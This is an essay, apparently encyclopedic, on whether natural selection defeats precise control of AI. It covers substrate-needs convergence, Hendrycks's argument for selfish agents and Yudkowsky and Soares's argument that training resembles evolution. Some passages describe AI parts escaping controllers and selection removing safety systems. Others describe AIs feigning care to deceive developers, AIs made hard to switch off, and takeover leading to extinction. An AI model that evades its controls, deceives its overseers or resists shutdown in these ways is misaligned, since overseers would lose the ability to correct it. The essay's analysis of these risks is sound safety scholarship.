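# Does Natural Selection Make Precise Control of AI Impossible?

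## Natural selection and the argument against precise control

Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because its members differ in traits they pass on, and some of those traits help them survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858 to explain how species change and why living things look designed. Several writers on AI safety now use it to argue that nobody will be able to hold an advanced AI system to the traits its makers chose, because selection, or something much like it, will change those traits.

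One reply is that selection is only a negative constraint, meaning that it rules out whatever cannot survive but favours no one outcome among the rest, so people are free to choose among them. How good this reply is depends on which of two evolutionary arguments it answers, which people often confuse, and on what "negative" and "control" mean.

### What natural selection requires

The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives his 1970 and 1978 versions. The members of a population must vary. The variants must differ in fitness, meaning how well they survive and reproduce. The variation must also be heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. None of these conditions refers to genes, or even to life, so people have asked whether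 selection also acts on ideas, immune cells and machines.

An older entry of the same title in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example simplified from H. B. D. Kettlewell's field experiments of the 1950s. Dark and light moths rest on tree trunks in a polluted wood, where birds spot the light ones more easily against the blackened bark. A biologist releases equal numbers of each and, three days later, recaptures twice as many dark moths as light ones.

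Suppose that this two-to-one difference is the only difference in breeding success, and that every moth has its parent's colour (a simplification, since real moths have two parents). If we start with 100 dark moths and 100 light ones, dark moths outnumber light ones by two to one in the next generation and make up 67% of the population. A generation later the ratio is four to one, or 80%, and then eight to one, or 89%. After ten generations it is 1,024 to one.

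This happens only when all the conditions hold. If all the moths are already dark, the birds can eat half of them without changing the mix of colours. If colour makes no difference to survival, the ratio changes only by chance, which biologists call drift. If colour depends on what the caterpillar ate, each generation starts again from the old mix, however many light moths the birds took from the last one. In the entry's second case, light caterpillars survive at twice the rate of dark ones, which exactly cancels the effect of the birds, so the ratio stays the same. Fitness depends on the whole life cycle, so seeing predators eat more of one kind of moth is not enough to establish that natural selection is occurring.

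Lewontin's conditions also leave open what does the sorting. Birds will do, and so will a pigeon breeder.

### Directional, stabilising and purifying selection

The moths are a case of directional selection, which moves a population steadily toward one variant. The same thing in genetic terms needs a little algebra. Take a gene with two versions, A and a, in a species whose members each carry two copies. Let p be the share of A in the population and q the share of a, and let w stand for the fitness of each combination. The share of A in the next generation is then

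p′ = (w_AA·p² + w_Aa·pq) / (w_AA·p² + 2·w_Aa·pq + w_aa·q²)

If the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have fitnesses of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, allele A rises in one generation from 50% to 56%, or from 90% to 92%. It keeps rising until allele a has almost disappeared.

If the fitness of the mixed type, Aa, rises from 0.8 to 1.2 while AA and aa stay the same, A no longer takes over. Its share settles at 75%, whether it starts above or below that level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this stabilising selection. Many biologists call it balancing selection and keep the other term for selection in favour of a middle value of some trait, such as birth weight. In both uses, selection holds a population in place. The sickle-cell gene behaves this way where malaria is common, since one copy protects against malaria and two cause disease. For people who now live in American cities, the same gene is only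 a burden. Remmelt Ellen, who argues that fully autonomous AI cannot be controlled, uses the gene in *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* (2025) to make the point that fitness is never a fixed property of a variant.

Purifying selection preserves a working trait by removing harmful variants as they arise. It is common because most random changes to a complicated thing that works make it work worse. People who call selection a negative constraint usually seem to have this kind in mind. Their description is fair for purifying selection but doesn't fit the moths well, since a colour that worked fine disappeared because another did better.

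### Three meanings of "negative"

Calling selection negative can mean that it works by elimination. Birds eat light moths, but they do not make any moth dark. Mutation supplies the new variants, and selection removes some of them. Some philosophers disagree and hold that selection is creative, because certain sequences of changes that would otherwise almost never occur together become likely under selection.

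It can also mean that selection cannot explain why an individual has the traits it has. On this view, predation by birds explains why most of the moths in the wood are dark, but a particular moth is dark because its parents were. Philosophers call this the negative view, and the dispute over it goes back to Elliott Sober and Karen Neander in the 1980s.

Or it can mean that selection sets only a minimum. A variant has to be good enough to survive, and selection doesn't favor some variants over others above that minimum.

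A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. The older encyclopedia entry also describes an annual plant that grows in dense patches where light is scarce. One strain sprouts faster, shades its neighbours and ends the season with more flowers, pollen and seeds. This fits the claim that selection works by elimination, since selection has not created a single tall plant. It conflicts with the claim that there is a fixed minimum, because the slower strain might have done well in a field of its own and loses ground only because its rivals are taller. The height a plant needs rises as the competition improves. Winter cold does set a fixed minimum, because a seed must survive the same cold whatever its neighbours do.

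The claim about individuals is just as separable. One can deny that selection explains the colour of any given moth and still think that it pushes the wood's moth population strongly toward dark colouring. If selection turned a population of AI systems away from what their makers wanted, its inability to explain the character of any one system would be little comfort. Elimination alone gives no freedom to choose, since the light moths were also lost through elimination. The reply from negative constraint therefore has to rest on the claim about a minimum, and on that minimum being fixed.

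### What precise control means

In the glossary page *Limits to Control* (2025), Ellen defines control as one system's ability to influence another into a desired subset of its possible states. Ellen's earlier essay *The Control Problem* takes the wording from a 2021 paper, *Impossibility Results in AI*. The definition doesn't specify how precise control must be, because the subset can be wide or narrow. From here on, precise control means keeping a system's chosen traits or effects within a stated margin for a stated time. The controller is whatever detects and corrects departures, whether a person, a program or the AI itself.

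Precise control can be defined more or less strictly. The strictest definition is exact control of every effect a system has, which nobody has over anything. Will Petillo, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, explains that even a superintelligent machine would lack it because sensors take in limited and noisy information, actuators have limited and noisy influence, and any model of the world leaves things out.

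A more modest aim is to hold chosen traits within a margin for a fixed period. For example, a developer might want an assistant that knowingly gives a false answer in fewer than one conversation in ten thousand over a year of use. That target is demanding, but it is clear what would count as meeting it. Another aim is to hold the same traits within the same margin indefinitely.

An argument against exact control may not rule out control within a margin of error. Petillo's own example is a gas in a closed container. No one can follow its chaotically moving atoms, yet its pressure is easy to predict because their movements average out. But when three bodies orbit one another, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially and the forecast fails. We can't tell which of these cases the world resembles for an AI acting on it just from the fact that sensors are noisy. To conclude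 that control will fail because some errors are inevitable, one must also show that the errors build up faster than a controller can remove them.

Ellen's standard of success is that the chance of AI causing human extinction stays below an acceptably low ceiling over a long period, for which Ellen suggests 500 years. This doesn't require perfect behavior, since an AI could lie to its users daily and still meet the standard. Twenty years of well-behaved systems would therefore not refute Ellen's claim. A proof of the claim would also leave open how well people can steer the systems of the next twenty years.

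### Selection on AI systems themselves

Some writers expect selection to act on AI directly. Hendrycks (2024), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, considers selection among competing AI agents. He argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies that erode human control. Petillo and Ellen argue that selection will act even within a single AI. A machine that maintains itself must keep replacing worn-out hardware and learning new code, so its parts keep changing, and some will be more likely than others to be kept and copied. They call their argument substrate-needs convergence, the claim that selection will push self-sustaining AI toward conditions that its hardware needs but living things cannot survive.

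Stripped to what the versions have in common, with the strong premise about control that Petillo and Ellen add, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems, or the parts of one, vary, carry their variations forward by copying or replacement, and differ in how well they persist and spread.
2. Selection will therefore act on them, whatever their makers intend.
3. Selection will push them toward a particular end, which is to keep themselves going and to grow.
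4. Holding them to their chosen traits against that push takes more correction than any controller can supply.
5. So the chosen traits will give way in time.

Petillo and Ellen extend the argument to human extinction, which requires two more premises: that machines and living things have incompatible physical needs, and that the machines would win the competition. They also claim more than Hendrycks does. He writes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable", whereas according to the introduction to Petillo's series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is impossible in principle.

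The negative-constraint reply is that premise 3 is false. If selection only removes systems that cannot sustain themselves, an honest system that can sustain itself survives as easily as a greedy one. Petillo thinks the premise is hardly controversial. He says that a part wholly focused on growth has an advantage over a part with some focus on it, which has an advantage over a part with none. He is claiming that the minimum needed to survive moves, which someone who believes it is fixed will not grant.

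Commenters on Petillo's essay thought the crux was a different premise, the one about how much control is possible (number 4 above, number 5 in his list of nine). How much correction a controller must supply depends on how strong selection is, so a successful attack on premise 3 would make premise 4 much harder to defend. Refuting premise 4 would not undermine premise 3 in the same way, because a very good controller could counteract even strong selection.

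### Evolution as a precedent for training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue from evolution in another way, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and the online supplements to it. They do not need selection to act on AI at all. Their concern is gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's AI models by adjusting billions of internal numbers, a little at a time, in whatever direction improves the model's score. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* they write that the people who develop AI this way are not in the position of an engineer designing a machine from first principles. They are in the position of natural selection, whose record with human beings Yudkowsky and Soares consider discouraging:

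1. Natural selection shaped human beings by one standard, inclusive fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes and counts its effect on relatives.
2. Human beings did not come to want that. They came to want things such as tasty food and sex, and when technology let them have these without spreading their genes, they took the offer.
3. Gradient descent shapes an AI in much the same way.
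4. So an AI trained toward a chosen aim will probably end up with other aims, and will pursue those once it is able to.

Birth control is the standard evidence for premise 2. *A lot of people want kids* predicts that AIs will invent something that relates to friendliness as birth control relates to genetic fitness. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* supports premise 3 by observing that natural selection and AI training both blindly adjust inner parameters to get a required outward behaviour, though it grants that the two also differ.

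Yudkowsky and Soares reach a narrower conclusion than Petillo and Ellen. Their book's thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, concerns superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques", so a better technique would answer it. They also doubt that the chosen aim gets into the system in the first place, whereas Petillo supposes for the sake of argument that it does and denies that it will stay there.

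The negative-constraint reply to this argument is that premise 1 is false. If selection only weeded out those who failed to reproduce, it never directed human beings toward an aim, so people who use birth control have not failed to achieve one. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* makes a similar argument. On premise 3, it adds that people who train a model to classify pictures keep the standard the same throughout, so the model should be much more likely to do exactly what they selected it for.

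Denying premise 1 offers no reassurance if premise 3 still stands. If evolution was only a filter, and training is much the same kind of process, then training is also only a filter. It discards models that behave badly, but leaves open which of many possible aims lies behind the good behaviour of those that remain. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this and be just as worried. Anyone who finds the negative-constraint reply reassuring must also show that training, unlike natural selection on this account, favours the aim people chose over the others that would have passed the filter.

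## The argument that selection on AI systems defeats any controller

Substrate-needs convergence is an argument about whether an AI's aim lasts, so even a training method that reliably gave an AI the aim its makers chose would not answer it. The argument comes from Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor. Ellen has defended it in several essays, and Petillo, with Ellen's help, wrote a summary that takes no side on whether it is true.

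### Petillo's nine steps

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo treats a superintelligent AI as a population of components and argues in nine steps, the last of which is the conclusion:

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that even a superintelligent AI cannot foresee.
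3. Among these effects, some newly learned or newly built parts will act to grow more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours these parts over parts that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding the original goals in place against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Parts that serve their own needs most efficiently will replace the others, in growing proportion.
7. Silicon machines and carbon-based life have incompatible physical needs.
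8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So the AI will eventually expand until it has destroyed all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Step 3 covers variation, in which Petillo includes much more than copying errors. A cosmic ray can flip a bit, but the AI also learns new code from its inputs, assembles hardware in slightly different ways and connects old components in new arrangements. Some variants will do badly and disappear. The AI will suppress others because they work against its goals. Petillo expects a few to protect themselves well enough to persist, and compares them with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist it and kill the host. He leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would suppress such variants better than an immune system does. It might do better because it is intelligent,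 or worse because it is larger and more complex and because parts that grow may help the whole system survive.

The example of cancer doesn't fully support step 5. Many people reach old age without a fatal tumour, so an imperfect controller can stay in control for a long time. Landry and Ellen need to show that no controller can stay in control permanently.

Petillo thinks step 7 is hardly controversial, since making silicon wafers requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. Yet people work in wafer plants and live near them, because the deadly conditions stay inside the equipment. The incompatibility becomes dangerous only if machines keep growing until they take the space, energy and materials that living things depend on. Petillo expects this because people have a motive to stop ruining their environment, since they would die too, and a machine on a different substrate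 has no such motive.

One objection is that the AI might leave the last pockets of life alone once they were no longer worth consuming. Petillo replies that sceptics must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits to every component of the AI indefinitely. That demand is fair if the aim is only to show that extinction is plausible, as his is. But anyone who claims to prove that extinction is inevitable must rule out every such explanation.

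In the comments, Petillo asked whether the argument would still apply if laboratories bred living creatures to do the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that it would not, or only to a limited extent. So even on Ellen's account, selection leads to extinction only if it acts on something whose bodily needs differ greatly from ours.

### Ellen's population of parts

Ellen's fuller version of the argument concerns what *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* calls fully autonomous AI. Such a system is made of hardware, keeps learning new code, and can sustain itself without people or any other organic life. It would have to run the mines, refineries, chip plants and power stations it depends on. Today's chatbots are far from meeting this definition, and in 2025 Ellen did not expect anything like a fully autonomous AI in the next few years.

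Ellen argues that this system is more like a population than a single machine. Its parts store different code and build one another's replacements, so selection can act on them even if the AI has no rivals.

Ellen uses "code" to mean any stable configuration that can affect the world, not only software. It makes sense to single out DNA in an animal because DNA keeps its form while the molecules around it move and react, but almost everything in a machine keeps its form. The layout of a circuit lasts for years and affects how well the machine makes the next machine, so Ellen counts it as code too. A controller that verified every line of software would miss this kind of variation. But selection needs variants that carry over to the next generation, so it may not act on everything this definition covers. A variation in one chip's circuit does not carry over if the factory prints every chip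 from the same master file.

As Ellen argues, some selection on AI systems will occur, because the alternative is that among quadrillions of variants not one ever has the slightest advantage. But that selection may be weak, and a variant with a small advantage often fails to spread. Ellen quotes a 2007 calculation by Yudkowsky, in which a gene that gives its bearers 3% more children has only a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 100,000, and takes 768 generations on average when it does.

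Ellen quotes these figures but rejects them as a guide to machines. Yudkowsky was thinking of random mutations that pass from parent to child. A learning machine writes its own new code, which is a far better source of useful variants than random error, and it can send that code to existing hardware in milliseconds. Ellen also argues, as with the sickle-cell gene, that no variant has a fixed advantage such as 3%.

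The first two points suggest that machines could evolve much faster than animals. The last supports Ellen's argument less than it seems to, because a variant whose advantage keeps changing may spread in one setting and decline in the next, so selection in any one direction could be weak. Ellen nonetheless estimates that human extinction would take hundreds of years at most, but leaves the calculation of actual rates to others.

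### Optimisation inside, selection outside

Substrate-needs convergence resembles an older idea, instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because those means help with almost any goal. In the comments on Petillo's essay, Ellen attributes instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the system, where code pursues explicit goals, and substrate-needs convergence to selection outside it, which doesn't require any component to pursue a goal.

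Suppose an AI runs a data centre by itself. It would be an example of instrumental convergence if a planning program worked out that it would finish its task sooner with cooler chips, and diverted a river to cool them. Substrate-needs convergence could drain the river without any program planning it. Suppose the cooling units have slightly different settings, and units that draw more water keep their chips working longer. If the AI uses the longest-lasting racks as the pattern for new ones, the site will draw more water as racks are replaced, until the river is dry.

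Someone who could read every plan in the system would find the first problem and miss the second. This is why Ellen thinks giving an AI good goals is not enough. But the river is equally low in both cases, so a controller that watched the water level would not need to know why it was falling. Ellen's argument is therefore a stronger objection to methods that inspect an AI's aims than to methods that monitor its effects.

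### A process with no target and a lethal destination

Ellen says that evolution is not directed toward any fixed outcome and keeps whatever happens to work, but also that it will lead a fully autonomous AI toward conditions in which people cannot live. These two claims seem to conflict.

A process without a target can still have a predictable result, as when water runs downhill. Ellen thinks the result of selection on AI systems is predictable because of their hardware. Variants and the circumstances that favour them change, but every variant has to help maintain or reproduce something made of hard parts. Because that requirement stays the same, Ellen expects its effects to add up.

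This removes the contradiction, but so far the argument leads only to an AI that keeps its hardware going. Ellen gives two quite different reasons for the further step to lethal conditions.

Part of the argument is that machines would do better in a world unlike this one, so selection pushes them to remake it. Ellen writes that the present world is very far from the best one for their survival and reproduction, but a footnote makes a possible exception for contained places such as mines, silicon refineries, chip cleanrooms and cooled server racks. This exception is large because these are the places where machines have unusual needs, and if they can meet those needs behind walls, they gain less from changing the air outside.

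The other reason is that hardware can survive a wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, so an AI could change its surroundings in many ways that would kill us but leave it unharmed. In this case selection only has to permit lethal conditions, not favour them. An AI that drifts among the conditions it can survive will probably, at some point, leave the much narrower range that people can survive.

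The negative-constraint reply does not answer this second reason. Ellen can agree that selection leaves many options open, and point out that most of them are deadly. The freedom to choose among them is then worth having only if someone can enforce the choice, which depends on the controller.

### Would selection remove the controller?

Ellen also claims that selection will work against the controller itself. The first example is *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite that makes infected rats lose their fear of the smell of cat urine. A cat eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. The parasite also infects about 30% of people. Ellen argues from this that something tiny can redirect the behaviour of something far more capable without the larger one noticing.

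But Ellen thinks the analogy fails in one respect. A parasite harms its host, so selection favours hosts that resist it. A variant that spreads through an AI at people's expense may not harm the AI, and may even help it. The safety system then burdens the machine, because it blocks useful changes for the sake of people who contribute nothing to the machine's upkeep. Ellen compares the safety system to a faulty immune system that attacks healthy gut bacteria, and predicts that selection will eliminate it.

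A little algebra shows what this prediction requires. Suppose that some parts of an AI escape the safety rules, and let r be their number divided by the number of parts that keep to the rules. If escaping lets a part spread faster by a fraction s in each round of replacement, and the controller finds and removes a fraction c of the escapers in each round, then after one round the ratio is

r′ = r(1 + s)(1 − c)

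With an advantage of 1% and no controller, escapers that start at one in a million become as numerous as the others after about 1,400 rounds. If the controller removes 2% of them in each round, they dwindle by about 1% a round instead. So Ellen has to show that safety puts a machine at a greater disadvantage than the controller can offset. A safety system that also caught faulty parts might put the machine at no disadvantage overall.

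Ellen would object to treating c as fixed. Escapers that the controller cannot detect last longest, so those that remain will be harder and harder to find, much as bacteria become resistant to an overused antibiotic. This is a serious difficulty for any controller, but it does not support her conclusion that evolution selects for lethal effects that nobody can correct. If a controller removes every lethal variant it can find, any lethal variants left will be ones it cannot find. But the harmless variants also remain, and removing the detectable lethal ones gives the undetectable lethal ones no advantage over them.

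### The premise about control

The argument depends on Petillo's step 5, which is that the gap between the control an AI needs and the control it can have is a difference in kind. He writes that proving this is beyond the scope of his essay, and he agreed with a commenter that the conclusion fails if step 5 is false.

Another commenter assumed that the proof existed somewhere and asked for a link. Ellen asked in reply whether the commenter would recognise a proof written in an unfamiliar analytical language, as impossibility proofs sometimes are, and gave Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Bell's theorem in physics as examples. In Ellen's experience, the discussion usually fails unless the other person spends at least a fifth as much time on the argument as Ellen spends explaining it. That may well be true, but the reply doesn't include a proof that an outsider could check, so step 5 has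 to rest on the informal arguments for it.

Ellen's 2025 essay supplies most of these. It divides control into five steps, which a controller must keep repeating:

1. Detect what is happening, through sensors.
2. Model the environment from what the sensors pick up.
3. Simulate how effects will spread through it.
4. Compare those effects with reference values, such as the conditions people need to survive.
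5. Correct the effects, through actuators.

Sensors, models and actuators are all imperfect, so the controller loses something at every step, and Ellen says these losses multiply. If each of the five steps correctly handled 99% of the effects that matter, together they would handle about 95%.

However, the loop repeats, so the controller may catch on its second pass what it missed on the first. If every pass had an independent chance of catching a given effect, only about one effect in 8,500 would escape three passes. Ellen's argument therefore requires the same effects to escape every time. Selection for effects the controller cannot detect would tend to produce this, but to show that control is impossible, the argument must also establish to what extent.

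Another argument is that errors become harder to define as systems grow. A controller can detect a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. A program's output is harder to judge, since the word "kill" may refer to a murder or to the blocking of a bill in parliament. A neural network can contain a hidden flaw that appears only when a particular input triggers it, and Ellen says that finding such flaws is computationally intractable. In a whole machine economy, an error might arise from the interaction of mines, factories and software that each work as intended. Ellen is surely right that no list of forbidden states would cover this, but people might still be able to recognise the errors that matter most for human extinction, some of which, such as falling oxygen levels, are fairly easy to define.

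Ellen also sees an infinite regress. A controller fast enough to keep up with the AI would have to be a machine that keeps learning, which would make it another fully autonomous AI in need of a controller. Sceptics answer that an unchanging core could supervise changeable tools. Ellen adds that no controller could compute in advance what the AI will learn, because the AI learns through feedback from a noisy world.

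Much successful control involves no such prediction, so that last point matters less. A thermostat measures the temperature and responds without predicting when someone will open a window. Feedback of this kind works when the harm shows up in time and can still be undone, so Ellen's case is strongest for harms that are sudden or irreversible.

A commenter on Petillo's essay objected that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates, that small errors do not have to compound, and that operators can stay below a system's limits and use the spare capacity for backups. The commenter argued that a more intelligent controller should find this easier. Ellen replied that today's systems are relatively static, and that backups may not work when the code and the hardware keep changing. Petillo added that a superintelligent AI would be managing the course of world events, a much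 bigger job than managing an aircraft.

Landry answered with the example of Boeing, which had extensive controls and tightened them after losing two 737 Max airliners. A door still came off one of its planes in flight. Landry argued that controls work for most problems most of the time, but fail where nobody thought to look. A controller needs an accurate model that includes the right parts of the world, and adding more layers of control does not settle which parts those are. In ordinary engineering, the number of unknown factors falls with experience, but Landry said we can never assume it will with an AI that is itself learning.

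The Boeing case shows that added control can leave gaps, but not that those gaps build up into catastrophe, and air travel is a poor example for arguing that they must. Landry's claim about unknown factors would support that argument if it were established. He offers it as a description of how AI differs from other engineering, without showing that the unknowns relevant to human survival keep pace with what the controller learns.

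Another commenter asked why a well-meaning AI could not reach Landry's conclusion and shut itself down, like a villager who learns that he is turning into a werewolf. Landry replied that this assumes the AI would still care about people by then. Ellen thought the two of them meant different things by alignment. Landry seems to grant that an AI could pursue the goals people gave it in familiar settings, but he thinks it could not care for everything people need in every setting. Petillo replied that it depends on timing. An AI still in the laboratory might only have to persuade its operators not to build it. One that already runs much of the world might make things worse by trying to stop, because the parts hardest to shut down would be the ones left running.

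### Hendrycks on competition between AI agents

Hendrycks's paper first appeared in 2023, two years before Ellen's essay, and claims less. He considers many AI agents run by competing companies and armed forces. He expects these agents to meet Lewontin's conditions because users want different things from them, developers copy what works, and some agents will spread more than others.

He expects selfishness because scruples limit an agent's options. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable. If it earns more, rivals will copy it or lose business to it. Similarly, an AI system so entangled in a company's daily work that nobody dares to switch it off is more likely to still be there in ten years than one that is easy to switch off. Ruthless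 AIs can therefore become common even if nobody wants them.

Hendrycks then considers what makes animals and people cooperate, and doubts that much of this would protect us from AI systems. Animals help relatives, but AI systems would be much closer kin to each other than to people. Trading favours works only while people have something to offer the AI systems.

None of this proves that control is impossible. Hendrycks thinks the strength of the selection pressure depends on things people can influence, above all how fiercely companies and countries compete. He recommends carefully designed training objectives, a built-in "conscience" that blocks harmful actions, regulation and international agreements. Ellen finds his claims roughly right but thinks they leave out the selection within a single AI. A treaty that ended a race between companies wouldn't stop hardware from wearing out.

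In the near term, Hendrycks's version is the harder one to dismiss with the negative-constraint reply, because companies already compete. An agent that loses customers to a less scrupulous rival might have been able to sustain itself otherwise. Its survival depends on its rivals, as the slower plant's did in the dense patch.

### Selfish effects and selfish motives

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and he says this requires no selfish intent. In everyday use the word describes motives, so an act can be selfish in one sense but not the other. A mother who loves her child for its own sake has unselfish motives, but her care is selfish in the evolutionary sense because it spreads her genes. Someone who minds a stranger's child purely for the money has a selfish motive, but the work is unselfish in the evolutionary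 sense if it helps that child survive and leaves the sitter with fewer children of their own.

Even if selection favours AI systems that are good at getting themselves copied, they won't necessarily be indifferent to people. If people prefer to keep and copy systems that care about human welfare, those systems will become more common. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, gives a related answer to Hendrycks by comparing AI development to domestication.

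Hendrycks could reply that people can only select for what they can see. An AI that merely appears to care would be copied as often as one that does care, and it could stop pretending whenever that was to its advantage. But such an AI has to be a patient and skilful deceiver, and developers might remove uncaring systems before any of them are that capable. An AI that does care can also be flexible, since it can break a rule when people's welfare depends on its doing so.

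A second reply is that motives may not matter, because an AI that crowds people out does them the same harm whether or not it means to. That is true, but if selfishness refers only to effects on spreading, it is close to a truism that selection favours it, and the case for danger then depends on a separate claim that what spreads best will harm people. That claim is doubtful while people do the copying. It becomes much more plausible once AI systems decide which AI systems to build, which Hendrycks expects competition to bring about. The objection from motives does not apply to Ellen's argument, since cooling units have no motives.

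### Selection for intelligence itself

In April 2026 an essay on the forum LessWrong, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, drew a different conclusion from similar premises. It argues against a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence. The usual example is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The essay accepts that such a mind is possible but argues that competition and self-improvement are unlikely to produce one.

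Part of the argument is that a fixed goal, such as making paperclips, puts an AI at a competitive disadvantage. As the AI learns more, its picture of the world changes, and it has to keep working out what "paperclip" means in each new picture. It must also resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable, while competing with systems that have to do neither. The essay, which draws on the philosopher Nick Land, predicts that the winners will be systems that value intelligence and keeping their options open, but not that they will be kind to people. The same reasoning applies to goals that people choose, since a system would also have to keep reinterpreting "honesty" or "human welfare".

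The burden may not be heavy enough to matter. A paperclip maker can pursue knowledge and computing power as means, and the essay concedes that this might look the same from outside as valuing them for their own sake. The essay also says the real crux is the objection that an AI with a dull goal might get far enough ahead to suppress all competition and then keep its goal. It answers that holding such a position would take constant thought. That gives the AI a reason to stay intelligent, but not obviously a reason to stop wanting paperclips. The essay says its argument would be weakened by, among other things, evidence that increasingly capable models keep their original training targets as their understanding of the world changes.

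A commenter objected that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent, because they fit their surroundings so well. Where copying is fast and takes few resources, huge numbers of simple, quickly changing programs might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. Ellen expects selection to favour whatever maintains hardware, Hendrycks expects ruthlessness, and the essay's author expects intelligence. One system could have all three traits, but they are distinct. We cannot use Lewontin's conditions to predict which would win, because that depends on what lets a system spread in its particular environment. People will have some influence over that environment for as long as they are building it.

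## The argument from human evolution to AI training

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about what training puts into an AI system to begin with. Their main evidence is human evolution. They argue that natural selection gave humans desires that only loosely match what it favoured.

### What human beings came to want

Soares gave a simple version of the argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Our ancestors enjoyed sweet and fatty foods, and in their environment this led them to eat well. Then people invented Oreos and Doritos, and better technology turned a small gap between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

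Many people badly want children, so children seem a harder case for him. The online supplements to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argue that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. Sperm banks pay their donors, though men who cared above all about spreading their genes would pay to donate. Few tyrants have used their power to father thousands of children. In the most industrialised regions, births per woman fell from three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023.

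Even the wish for children may not be a wish to spread genes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, giving them a long life free of illness with no side effects or change in personality. They think most parents would be delighted for their children to have it, even though the children would then carry none of their parents' genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed so that something else could use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Someone who wanted above all to spread their genes would have strong reason to agree.

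These cases make it hard to believe that people value genetic fitness for its own sake, and evolutionary psychologists have long agreed. A commenter on Soares's essay points out that Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected this idea in the late 1980s. They held that animals and people have many separate psychological adaptations, each tracking something that usually correlates with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

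One reason is that a desire to spread your genes helps only if you can work out how to do it. As Yudkowsky observes in *Thou Art Godshatter*, human brains can now connect a trait to reproductive success, but they have had the idea of natural selection for less than two centuries. An animal can feel hunger without any notion of a gene, and people already felt it when they first learned about genes.

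Soares treats whether this is bad news for AI as a separate question. He claims that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that ours include genetic fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He argues that two aims that lead to the same actions when there are few options can lead to very different actions when there are many. An AI that had acquired a goal close to kindness might treat people well for years, then find a way to satisfy that goal without benefiting them.

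### Impossible in principle, or out of reach for now

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think control is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares present methods to sigmoids, the fragile mathematical functions that researchers used in neural networks for decades. Researchers later replaced them with a simpler function, which only turns negative numbers into zero and worked much better. He expects the first attempt at a superintelligence to come before anyone has found the equally simple ideas that would make it safe.

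The supplement *Human Values Are Contingent* takes the same position. It says that getting AIs to want the right things robustly "doesn't seem theoretically impossible", and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect researchers to make progress with many decades of work and unlimited retries. The book's thesis is limited to superintelligence built with current techniques and, as Lawfare quotes it, based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

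Being able to retry matters as much as having decades to work on the problem. If a weak system misbehaves, its developers can study what went wrong and train it again. Yudkowsky thinks a comparable mistake with a powerful enough system would kill everyone, so nobody could learn from it. Experiments on weak systems help, but training has to happen where failure is harmless, and the good behaviour then has to carry over to situations where failure is dangerous.

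He also isn't asking for precision. He says he would accept a powerful AI that did its job with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If present methods cannot achieve even that, they cannot keep a superintelligence's traits within a narrow margin. But he is speaking only of present methods, whereas Ellen and Landry deny that any method will ever be good enough.

### Selection of and selection for

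In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober drew a distinction that helps explain how a process can favour one thing and leave behind a desire for another. He illustrated it with his young son's toy, a closed cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs. Each disc has smaller holes than the one above it. When the child shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls fall to the bottom.

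Suppose all the smallest balls happen to be green and the others are not. The toy collects green balls at the bottom, so there is selection of green balls. But there is selection for smallness only, because the balls get through due to their size, and a small red ball would have fallen just as far.

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, uses causation to distinguish selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with it do better on average than those without it, for whatever reason. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outlive animals without them, pumping and thumping will both spread, though the noise does nothing for the animal.

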